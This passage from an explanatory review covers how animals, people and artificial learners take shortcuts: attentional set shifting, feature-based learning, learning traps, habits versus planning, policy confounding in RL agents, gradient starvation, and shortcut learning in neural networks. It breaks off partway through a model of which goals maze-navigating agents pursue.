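In *Locus coeruleus modulation of prefrontal dynamics during attentional switching in mice*, mice dug for a reward in material that varied in texture and odour. In most stages, the digging material showed where the reward was and the odour was irrelevant. The mice needed 10 trials on average to reach the criterion when a new pair of materials replaced the old one, but 17 when odour became relevant instead.

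A mouse that attends only to the material has fewer rules to test. Suppose it finds a reward in a bowl of sawdust that smells of mint. If only the material matters, one success shows that sawdust is the right choice. A mouse that considers both material and smell can't tell which one matters until sawdust and mint are in different bowls. But when the reward follows the mint, the mouse that attends only to the material keeps testing materials, even though none of them predicts the reward.

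The difference of seven trials therefore combines a benefit and a cost:

17 − 10 = (baseline − 10) + (17 − baseline)

The baseline is the number of trials an equally practiced mouse would need if it had no reason to prefer either dimension. The first bracketed term is the number of trials the bias saves when the old dimension still matters, and the second is the number it adds when that dimension no longer matters.

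| Baseline | Trials saved by the bias | Trials lost to the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 13 | 3 | 4 |
| 17 | 7 | 0 |

The two shifts alone can't show which row is right. That would take a third group of mice, trained on problems in which material and odour were relevant equally often.

Another problem with the figure of seven trials is that the shift always went from material to odour, so the mice may simply find odours harder to learn about in this task. Training half the mice in the opposite direction would rule this out. The 18 rats in *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* had a more varied task, in which odour, coloured lights or location could each determine the correct arm of a maze. The paper explains their choices by how they divided attention among these dimensions.

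People take a similar test on a computer, with patterns made of lines and shapes, and move on after six correct choices in a row. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* accounts for their results with a model that learns at more than one level.

Faster learning when the same dimension stays relevant supports Mackintosh's account of attention over Pearce and Hall's. Every bowl has both a material and an odour, so both are present whenever the outcome is surprising. The Pearce–Hall rule would therefore raise and lower attention to them together, and the mouse would have no reason to attend more to material than to odour on the next problem.

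### Learning about features instead of objects

A learner can also save effort without ignoring anything, by learning about features and adding them up. Suppose objects vary in colour, shape and pattern, with three possibilities for each. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 objects but only 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 features. Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues (2017) point out in *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision* that, in general, m dimensions with n possibilities each give n^m objects and n × m features.

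Learning about features also gives the learner more information from each trial. If it tries every object once, it has one result for each object but nine for red, nine for square and so on. It can also guess the value of an object it has never tried. A learner that keeps a separate value for each object could adjust faster by using a larger step size, but its estimates would then change sharply after every lucky or unlucky result. Learning about features speeds up adjustment without making the estimates unstable in this way.

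The method fails if features predict the outcome only in combination, like the light and tone that signalled food only when exactly one of them was on. If red squares and blue triangles always bring a reward, while red triangles and blue squares never do, a learner that adds up features will value all four objects equally.

Farashahi and colleagues tested how people choose between the two methods. In two experiments the objects were red or blue squares and triangles, and the chances of reward changed every 48 trials. There were four objects and four features, so learning about features didn't reduce the number of values to learn. Sixty-four of the 92 participants did better than chance.

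When the features were a good guide to the objects' values, learning about features best explained the choices of 38 people, and learning about whole objects best explained those of five. When the features were a poor guide, learning about features best explained the choices of five people, and learning about whole objects those of 16. The preference for features in the first case supports the idea that people use them to keep up with change, and not only to reduce how much they have to learn.

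In two further experiments, the chances of reward stayed the same throughout. With nine objects, people relied mostly on features at first and gradually shifted to whole objects. The weight on objects in their estimates rose from 0.32 to 0.62, where 0.5 means relying on both equally. With 16 objects, that weight rose only from 0.17 to 0.24. The difference may be partly because the features were also a better guide in the larger set.

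Starting with features and correcting later is a sensible way to use a shortcut, because the learner gets quick, rough answers and can still find the combinations. Soltani and Koechlin (2021), in *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, conclude from this and related studies that people's choice of method depends on how fast things change, how many objects there are, and how well features predict their value.

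### Credit for features that don't matter

People don't always learn to ignore what is irrelevant. *Credit assignment to state-independent task representations* (Shahar, Moran and colleagues, 2019) studied 769 people aged 14 to 24 who chose between abstract images in two stages to win play money. They pressed a left or right key to pick the image on that side. The images swapped sides at random, so the chance of winning depended only on the image, and the key was irrelevant.

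Winning with an image raised the chance of choosing it again by 37 percentage points if it stayed on the same side, but by only 21 if it switched sides. A person who had learned that the side was irrelevant would have responded to a win the same way in both cases.

A win also made people about 4 points more likely to press the same key when the next pair of images was completely different. The same was true when they moved on to the first stage of the next round. Learning about each combination of image and key could explain the previous result, but not these. People must have given some credit to the key itself, or to the side of the screen, which the experiment couldn't separate from the key.

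Practice didn't reduce the effect. This is a problem for Mackintosh's rule, under which attention to the key should fade because the image is the better predictor. But people had to keep the key in mind to respond, which may have made it hard to ignore. The effect was smaller in people who planned ahead more, using what they knew about how the first stage led to the second. Shahar and colleagues suggest that a good mental model of the task helps people restrict credit to the features that matter, but a correlation can't show that the model is the cause.

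Outside the laboratory, crediting a location with a reward is often reasonable, since food usually stays where it was. A tendency that is useful almost everywhere might well persist through a few hundred trials in which it doesn't help.

### Traps that experience doesn't correct

In most of these experiments, the learner receives the evidence that would correct its bias, even if it learns from that evidence slowly. The mouse that ignores odours still smells them and gets no reward when it digs in the wrong bowl. A bias can do more lasting harm if it also stops the learner from collecting evidence.

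Suppose berries are poisonous only if they are both red and spotted. Half of all berries are red and, independently, half are spotted. A good berry is worth 1 and a poisonous one −3. An animal that attends only to colour finds that red berries are worth (1 − 3)/2 = −1 on average, so it stops eating them. It now earns an average of 0.5 per berry it comes across, while an animal that knew the full rule would earn 0.75. Because it no longer eats red berries, it never finds out that the ones without spots are safe.

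In 2018 the psychologists Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis called a stable false belief of this kind a learning trap. In their experiments, people chose whether to approach or avoid items that varied in several features. They found out whether an item was harmful only if they approached it. Many settled on a rule about one feature, although harm depended on two, and so kept avoiding items that were safe.

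Both parts of the trap are reasonable by themselves. Attending to one feature speeds up learning, and avoiding things that seem harmful prevents losses. If the animal also saw what happened to others that ate red berries, it could notice that half of them were unharmed. If it attended to both features, it would avoid only the poisonous berries.

Children seem less prone to such traps. Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik reported in 2022 that preschool and early school-aged children explored more than adults in a task of this kind and learned the true rule better, even though they expected exploring to lead to losses. The difference in learning came largely from what each group had tried, because each learned like the other when shown the kind of evidence the other usually collected.

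## Habits that work only while circumstances stay the same

A learner can also save effort when choosing. The quickest way is to store one value for each action and take the action with the highest value. Computer scientists call this model-free learning, because the learner needs no model of where its actions lead. A model-based learner, or planner, remembers where each action leads and how much reward is there, and calculates the values when it has to choose.

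Suppose a rat can turn left or right at the start of a maze. Turning left takes it into a room whose only exit leads to a red box with 10 pellets. Turning right takes it into another room, which leads to a white box with 4 pellets. With γ = 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

Once the rat knows the maze, the experimenter either swaps the food, so that the white box has 10 pellets and the red box has 4, or swaps the passages, so that the left room leads to the white box and the right room to the red one. The rat then starts in each room several times and discovers the change by walking on to the box. Either change makes turning right worth 9 and turning left worth 3.6, but the rat hasn't made either turn since the change.

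Back at the start, a planner immediately turns right, because it combines what it knows about the turns with what it has just learned about the rooms and boxes. A learner with stored values turns left, because it updates the value of a turn only after making it. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains that such a learner has to correct its values gradually when its surroundings change.

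With a step size of 0.5, one trip in each direction brings the stored values of both turns to 6.3, and a second trip each way puts the right turn ahead. A learner that always took the turn with the higher stored value would keep turning left, because the value of turning left would fall towards 3.6, the stored value of turning right, but never below it.

Planning takes more work, though. This maze has only two routes to check, but a maze with two choices at each of ten steps has 1,024.

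### Storing where each action leads

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed a compromise called the successor representation. The learner stores how often it expects to visit each place, counting later visits for less, and keeps a separate list of the reward in each place. *Reward Bases* shows how the two combine. Let r be the list of rewards, V the list of values, and T the table of probabilities of moving from each place to each other place under the current policy:

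V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + …

V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

Tr is the average reward one step ahead, and T²r is the average reward two steps ahead. The identity matrix, I, accounts for the present place. M is the successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines each entry in M as the discounted time the learner can expect to spend in one place after starting from another.

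In the maze, the learner can keep a row of M for each turn, counting from the room that the turn leads to:

| | Left room | Right room | Red box | White box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

When the food changes places, the learner only has to update r. Turning left is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and turning right 0.9 × 10 = 9. When the passages change, r stays the same but both rows of M are out of date. The learner corrects a row only after making that turn, so until it turns left again, it still expects the left turn to lead to the red box.

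| Learner | After the food swap | After the passage swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Turns left (wrong) | Turns left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Turns right | Turns left (wrong) |
| Planner | Turns right | Turns right |

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues tested people with both kinds of change. In the first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, and rated which starting picture led to more reward. They then saw only the last two pictures of each sequence, with either the rewards or the links between pictures swapped, and rated the starting pictures again.

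According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers had traditionally taken success after a change in either the rewards or the links as a sign of planning. A planner should adjust equally well to both changes, but people changed their ratings more when the rewards had moved than when the links had. They also took longer to answer after a change in the links.

People might learn about links more slowly than about rewards. One planner simulated in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* learns this way, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links. Momennejad and colleagues had addressed this possibility in their second experiment, in which 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, only a reward changed, but that changed which exit from one of the middle rooms was best.

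Suppose the left room of the rat's maze also has a door to a blue box, which the rat never uses because the box is empty. The experimenter then puts 20 pellets in the box. A planner would see that turning left now leads to 20 pellets. A learner with a successor representation wouldn't, because M depends on the learner's own policy as well as on the layout of the maze, so its row for turning left contains only the places the learner used to go.

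After this change, people's odds of switching to the better first choice were about half as high as after a simple change of rewards, and similar to their odds after a change in the links. Slow learning about links can't explain the difficulty, because the links had stayed the same.

A learner that used only a successor representation would never have switched in these two conditions, but many people did. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine a successor representation with planning. A model of this combination fitted the results well, but in the first experiment it had two adjustable settings, while the model of each method alone had one. People's unequal response to the different changes is therefore stronger evidence for the combination than the model's fit.

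### Rats that keep working for food they don't want

Psychologists have long studied habits in rats by changing the value of food. In a study published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while giving them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food, which put them off that food. When the researchers returned the lever, rats that disliked the earned food pressed the lever less than rats that disliked the free food.

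The lever produced no food during this test, so the rats couldn't learn from the unpleasant food that pressing was no longer worthwhile. They must have combined their memory of what food the lever produced with their new dislike of that food. A rat with only a stored value for pressing couldn't have done this, although one with a successor representation could.

Adams reported in 1982 that rats lost their flexibility with more practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the pellets became associated with illness, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Their pressing had become a habit, triggered by the situation whether or not they still wanted the pellets.

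The way rewards are scheduled also matters, not only the amount of practice. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared rats that got food after a certain number of presses with rats that got it for the first press after a certain time. Pressing faster earns more food under the first arrangement but hardly any more under the second. Only the rats on the timed arrangement kept pressing after the food lost its value. Dickinson suggested that an animal stays sensitive to the outcome as long as it experiences a relation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. After long practice, a rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences this relation, even if it still exists.

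### Choosing between planning and stored values

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed another explanation in 2005, that the brain estimates values both by planning and from stored values, and acts on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Planning can make good use of a few experiences, because each one improves knowledge of a link that may be part of many routes. Stored values need more experience to become reliable. But planning also involves calculation errors, which don't disappear with practice and build up over longer routes.

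To illustrate, let the uncertainty of a stored value be 4/n after n rewards. Let the uncertainty of planning be 1/n plus 0.01 for each step to the food. For a press two steps from the food:

| Rewards so far | Stored value | Planning | Which controls behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.120 | Planning |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.030 | Planning |
| 500 | 0.008 | 0.022 | Stored value |

With these invented numbers, the stored value takes control after 150 rewards, which fits Adams's results. For an action one step from the food, such as going to the tray, it would take control only after 300. The habit persists even when the food makes the rat ill away from the lever. The rat hasn't pressed the lever since then, so the stored value still looks reliable.

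Whether people plan or rely on habit may also depend on whether planning is worth the effort. In *When models matter* (2026), people did a task with several starting situations. Those who had often switched between situations during training later planned more than those who had mostly repeated the same one. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of planning against its benefits, since planning lets them apply what they learned from one starting situation to another. But frequent switching could leave stored values out of date and therefore more uncertain, so the result might also follow from Daw, Niv and Dayan's proposal.

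### Is there a separate habit system?

Researchers have found it harder to train habits in people than in rats. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people less sensitive to changes in the value of an outcome. A few sessions may be too little training for a person, or the change may be so obvious that people stop and think. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues found that well-practised people fell back on old responses after the correct ones changed, mainly when they had to answer very quickly. With more time, they could correct themselves. This suggests that practice can create habits in people that don't show up in slower tests.

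Collins and Cockburn (2020) argue in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* that dividing behaviour between a model-free and a model-based system is too simple. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants looks model-free, but a planner would do the same if it used the wrong model, failed to update its goal or miscalculated. A model-free learner can also look like a planner if it is helped by working memory or a successor representation.

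Both methods need a way to judge how good an outcome is, and neither determines how often to explore. They can also be combined, with a planner looking a few steps ahead and using stored values for the later steps. A drug that makes people plan less could have affected any of the several abilities that planning requires.

If habits came from model-free learning, people with stronger habits should also show more model-free learning in other tasks. According to Collins and Cockburn, studies have found the expected link between planning and sensitivity to outcomes, but have had more trouble finding one between habits and model-free learning.

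Most researchers measure model-free learning in people with a two-step task. The first choice usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another, where a second choice may win a reward. After a win that followed a rare transition, a model-free learner tends to repeat its first choice, while a planner tends to switch because the other option leads more reliably to the situation where it won. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* argues that even behaviour in this task doesn't divide simply into model-free learning and planning. A person who plans with a mistaken idea of the task could look partly model-free.

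One alternative to model-free learning is that people plan with whole sequences of actions and then carry them out without checking each step. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports two experiments that distinguish between these explanations, and the results support a role for model-free learning.

Newer work questions whether stored values, at least in their usual form, can explain even simple choices. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people choose repeatedly among four actions whose rewards drifted over time. They then predicted the choices of people whose data they hadn't used to build the models:

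| Model | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best model with stored values | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Recurrent neural network | 68.3% |

Letting the model with stored values learn any update rule hardly helped, so the usual formula wasn't the problem. The recurrent network could keep a much richer memory of past trials, and Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people do too. Their results show that one running value per action leaves out much of what people use. The task can't measure how much people rely on planning, because it didn't require them to plan several steps ahead.

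Fast responses may not always be model-free. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) found that model-based learning affects people's automatic evaluations as well as their deliberate ones. Fluhr (2025) examined the idea that people form habits by choosing something often, whatever the reward. People's behaviour supported this idea, but brain scans showed no significant sign of it in the expected regions. In a study of 179 people, *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly* (2026) linked differences in these signals to differences in how people control their behaviour.

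"Model-free" and "model-based" are still useful terms for describing what a learner stores and what it calculates. But there is little reason to expect every action to belong to one or the other, and failing a devaluation test doesn't by itself show that an animal has used stored values.

### When the agent's own route makes a cue seem unnecessary

Artificial agents can also form habits by ignoring information that they no longer need on their usual route. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) attribute these habits to policy confounding, in which the agent's regular way of acting creates a spurious correlation. In some other cases, the false cue is already in the training environment.

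The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent always sees its location, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start. It can remember what it saw earlier. It has to travel to the far end, where there is a goal of each colour. It gets 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other, and it loses 0.1 at every step.

A trained agent goes up straight away if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then takes the shortest route to the goal. As long as it does this, being on the upper route means that the signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal and go by its location. In the test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slide from one route to the other. An agent that saw green may then end up on the lower route and head for the purple goal.

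Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method that learns only from what the agent does under its current policy. They tracked the return, or total reward per episode, averaged over ten training runs. The return rose and stayed high without ice, but with ice it rose at first and then fell as the agents settled on their preferred routes. Choosing the wrong goal reduces the return by 2 for a journey of the same length.

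To check what the agents were using, the researchers changed only the signal in an agent's memory, from green to purple. After 10,000 steps of training, the switch strongly affected the agent's choice near the end of the upper route. After 100,000 steps, it had no effect there, and the signal mattered only at the start.

The agent had therefore learned to use the right cue and then, through further practice, stopped using it, much as Adams's rats became less sensitive to the value of their food. But the rats worked for food they no longer wanted, while the agent chose the wrong way to get a reward that was worth as much as before. Dickinson's explanation of the rats' behaviour is closer to policy confounding, because in both cases steady behaviour hides a relation that the learner would need to know if circumstances changed.

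### Enough information everywhere, or only on the usual route

A state representation is the part of the available information that the agent keeps. Let s be the full state, including everything the agent has observed so far, and k(s) the part it keeps. The representation is Markov if two conditions hold for every state and every action, a:

reward(s, a) = reward(k(s), a)

P(next k(s) given s and a) = P(next k(s) given k(s) and a)

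In a Markov representation, the information that the agent discards must not help predict the reward or what the agent will keep at the next step. The representation is minimal if the agent can't discard anything else. In the Frozen T-Maze, a minimal representation contains the original signal and the current location.

A representation is π-Markov, where π is the policy, if the same conditions hold in the states the policy visits and for the actions it takes there. On the agent's two usual routes, the location is enough from the first step on.

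A π-Markov representation only has to work in the states that policy π visits. Suau and colleagues prove that for every policy and every minimal Markov representation, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no extra variables and sometimes needs fewer. It needs no extra variables because a representation that works in every state also works in the states the policy visits. The agent may also be able to drop a variable that matters only in states the policy never visits. For example, an agent that always stays in its starting state and gets the same reward needs no variables at all.

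An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always gets a reward of 1, but if someone places it there, it gets 1 or −1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues define policy confounding as occurring when what the agent finds by following its policy differs from what it would find if someone set the variables it keeps. They prove that this happens whenever a policy lets the agent drop a variable from a minimal representation.

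A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. If an agent always takes the same steps from the same starting point, a clock shows where it is. It could then choose every move by the time alone, but after a single delay its moves would no longer match its position.

The problem doesn't depend on memory. In another maze, called Diversion, the agent always sees which column and row it is in. Its best route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the row, and it goes wrong when a diversion forces it into the bottom row. All these alternative routes were possible in the original mazes, so the agents failed on a different path through a familiar task.

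### Keeping the training varied

One remedy is to train the agent on experience from many policies. Suau and colleagues tried this with DQN (deep Q-network), a method that stores past experiences and learns from random samples of them. Agents that could store 100,000 experiences did as well on the ice as off it, long after they had settled on the best route. Agents that could store only 10,000 got worse on the ice, because new experiences had replaced the early ones and left mostly examples of the usual routes.

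Random actions also helped. DQN agents with the smaller store coped with the ice if they kept acting at random 10% of the time after they had learned the task. PPO agents no longer got worse on the ice when random actions replaced 20% of their own. However, random actions can be dangerous outside a simulation, and too many of them can change which policy is best.

They also failed in a third maze, Key2Door, where the agent has to collect a key at the beginning of a corridor and open a door at the end. The agent normally has the key by the time it gets near the door, so it learns to choose its actions based on its location. When it starts near the door without the key, it tries to open the door anyway.

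Figures for a similar corridor in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggest why noise isn't enough. An agent that moves entirely at random still has the key on 83% of its visits to the cell beside the door. An agent that takes the best action 80% of the time has the key on 99.7% of its visits there, so it gets very few chances to learn what happens without it.

### Giving rare experiences more weight

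Suau's analysis concerns a change to how the agent learns from its experience. Methods such as PPO adjust the probability of each action the agent has tried. They can do this in proportion to the action's value, Q, or in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = Q − V

V is the agent's estimate of the average value of the situation. Researchers normally subtract it to make learning less erratic. Suau argues that subtracting it also counters policy confounding.

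Suppose the agent in the corridor keeps track only of its location. It then has a single V for the cell beside the door, whether or not it has the key. For an agent that moves at random, Suau's figures give:

| What the agent does beside the door | Share of visits | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right with the key | 0.416 | 1 | 0.305 |
| Goes left with the key | 0.416 | 0.662 | −0.033 |
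| Goes left without the key | 0.084 | 0.038 | −0.657 |
| Goes right without the key | 0.084 | 0 | −0.695 |

Weighting each Q by its share of visits gives a V of 0.695. If the agent learns from Q, going right with the key strongly encourages it to go right again, while going right without the key has no effect. If it learns from the advantage, the rare mistake has more than twice the effect of the common success, in the opposite direction. Once the agent takes the best action 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 for the success and −0.994 for the mistake.

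Suau shows that this follows from a general formula:

advantage = (1 − p) × (Q − average Q of the alternatives)

Here p is how often this combination of state and action occurs among all the visits that look the same to the agent. As a combination becomes more common, 1 − p shrinks and the agent learns less from it. For going right with the key, p is 0.416 and the alternatives have an average Q of 0.477, so the advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305.

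Averaged over enough episodes, learning from Q and learning from the advantage change the policy in the same direction. But agents learn from small batches of experience, and late in training a batch may contain no visits without the key. An agent that learns from Q then keeps strengthening its habit of going right, while one that learns from the advantage hardly changes.

In all three mazes, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the changed versions. Those trained on Q did poorly in the changed versions. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

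The PPO agents in 2023 failed on the ice even though they too were learning from advantages. Suau thinks a common programming choice was responsible. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, so if nearly all of them are tiny, rescaling makes them large again. When Suau restored this step in Key2Door, the agents again did poorly in the changed version.

The method has been shown to work only in small mazes designed to bring out the problem, and Suau doesn't claim that it guarantees a representation based on causes. The formula also assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from the rewards it actually collects. If a network that ignores the key also estimates Q, the formula no longer holds in this form.

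It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes directly from giving rare experiences more weight. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using many different routes, while those trained on Q settled on one route for each signal. When routes vary, an agent's location doesn't reveal the signal, so this variety alone could have kept the agents using the signal. Training both kinds of agent on the same mixture of routes would help separate the two effects.

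## Which cue a neural network settles on

Suppose every object that an agent is rewarded for reaching in training is a red cross. Colour and shape predict the reward equally well, so more of the same training can't show which one matters. If the agent later has to choose between a red ring and a blue cross, its choice depends on which feature it learned more about.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the network adjusts its weights, or connection strengths, to reduce the error, making larger changes to the weights that influence the error more. This favours cues that produce a strong signal inside the network.

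### How a strong cue starves a weak one

Suppose a network has to predict from a lamp and a tone whether food is coming. The lamp gives an input of 3 before food and −3 otherwise, while the tone gives 1 and −1. Both cues are always right. In the simplest network, the score for the correct answer is

score = 3 × lamp weight + 1 × tone weight

and the network gives the correct answer a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Each step of learning then follows this rule:

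change in weight = step size × (1 − p) × size of the input

The error, 1 − p, is the same for both cues. With a step size of 0.5 and both weights starting at zero:

| Step | Error before the step | Lamp weight | Tone weight | Tone weight if there were no lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.83 |

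The first step changes the tone's weight by the same amount with or without the lamp. But by the second step the lamp has removed most of the error, so the network learns little more about the tone. If the lamp fails after four steps, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 58%, compared with 70% if it had learned from the tone alone. If the lamp and tone disagree, it gives the lamp's answer a probability of 94%.

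Cues compete in the same way under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Here both cues are present from the start and the stronger one limits learning about the weaker one, which psychologists call overshadowing. In blocking, by contrast, one cue is learned before the other is introduced.

A second layer makes the imbalance worse. If each cue's signal passes through two weights that multiply each other, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so what the network has already learned about a cue speeds up further learning about it. If all four weights start at 0.1, the score after five steps is about 2.5, the same as after one step in the simple network. But the tone's overall weight is only 0.055 instead of 0.25, and the lamp's is 15 times the tone's.

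*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave a general definition in *Gradient Starvation*, by which one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples.

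They illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can get every position right by following the arrows, which leaves no error from which to learn chess. This starvation is harmless if the arrows are always there, and it can even help by keeping the network from fitting accidental details. It becomes a problem if the arrows disappear, because the network hasn't learned to choose moves without them.

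### A penalty on confidence

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the network's score. The penalty reduces the benefit of increasing the network's confidence based on one feature.

One test of the penalty used handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. The digits were red or green, and colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test examples right, while one trained with the penalty got 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits got 73.0%, close to the 75% maximum set by the deliberately mislabelled examples.

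The penalised network had still learned the colours. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored only 9.4%. But the penalised network's predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh them. However, the researchers used the test set to choose the penalty's strength, which they couldn't do if they didn't know how the cues would change.

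In the lamp and tone example, the penalty would not change the balance between the cues, because the two weights would still grow in a ratio of 3 to 1. The penalty works only if the cues vary separately in some examples, as colour and shape did in some of the training digits.

### Easy to learn or worth learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many such failures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They use "shortcut" more narrowly, for a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their simplest example, a network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. It relied on position, so it did no better than chance when the positions changed.

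They also describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier work had often mixed together. Predictivity is how often a feature gives the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built data with two features, one of which was right 90% of the time, and varied the predictivity and signal strength of the other. Networks relied on the stronger signal more than the best possible classifier would, even when it was right less often, such as when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong. This bias grew as the researchers added layers.

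Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, showed little bias. If the cues are sometimes wrong, a linear network can eventually make up for a weak signal with a larger weight. This didn't happen in the lamp and tone example because both cues were perfect, so no mistake ever corrected the balance.

The same bias appeared in photographs of birds against land or water. A standard image network recognised birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately when Hermann and colleagues made the background smaller or removed its colour. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks relied on a few coarse patterns in textured images instead of many fine details that were more predictive.

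Availability is harder to define and measure than predictivity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing accounts of what makes a feature easy, such as how simply it can be described or how well a linear rule can read it from an untrained network. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a feature's measured availability rose when the feature agreed with the correct label more often, so at least one measure of availability doesn't fully separate it from predictivity.

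LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, examined whether a network that learns a shortcut eventually learns the harder rule too. The rule had the same form as "food comes when exactly one of the light and tone is on", and a third cue agreed with the answer on nearly every trial. They proved that the network learns the third cue first and gets almost all the exceptions wrong (the trials where that cue disagrees with the answer), even with enough examples to learn the correct rule if the third cue were absent. The proof applies only when the exceptions are extremely rare. When they were more common, preliminary results suggested that the network eventually learns the correct rule too, without forgetting the shortcut.

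A network can also learn a feature and hardly use it. In 2020 Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that combined a simple digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The digit and the photograph each always indicated the right answer. Replacing the photograph made no difference to the networks' answers. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that networks trained on this task do learn information from the photograph.

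More data can push a network towards a more complex cue. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest combined description of a rule and its mistakes. A shortcut is short to describe, but its mistakes add up as the data grow, until a more complex rule with fewer mistakes gives a shorter total description. They also found cases where less data was better, because it kept the network from learning a complex cue that was unreliable.

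The training method may also matter. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), learning from all the data at once favours shortcuts, while learning from small random batches favours features that are always correct. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learned from random batches and still came to rely on the shortcut, but their proof assumes very large batches, which are much less random. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) suggests taking larger steps during training, so that a surprising exception can undo a growing reliance on a shortcut.

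### Agents that look for coloured shapes

All these networks classified examples. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which cue an agent follows when choosing where to go. Their agents navigated small random mazes, seen as images, and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue.

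They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 96 more. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. Adding one colour and two shapes for these tests gave 24 objects, or 276 pairs, and they tested each agent on every pair in 100 mazes.

Training had never required these agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating. In the remaining pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often 89.7% of the time.

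Shape generally mattered more than colour, but this depended on the features. An agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses more than red objects, while one trained on a red diamond favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The maze walls were also black, which probably made that colour a poor guide to the object's location.

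Early goals continued to influence agents after training switched to a new goal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still tended to pursue blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on the red cross.

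### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Brown and Young's model predicts these preferences from the list of objects an agent was trained on. It works in four steps:

1. It gives each colour and shape a value, and adds the values of an object's two features to get the object's value, v.
2. It converts this into the probability that the agent pursues the object when nothing else is available, p = e^v/(1 + e^v).
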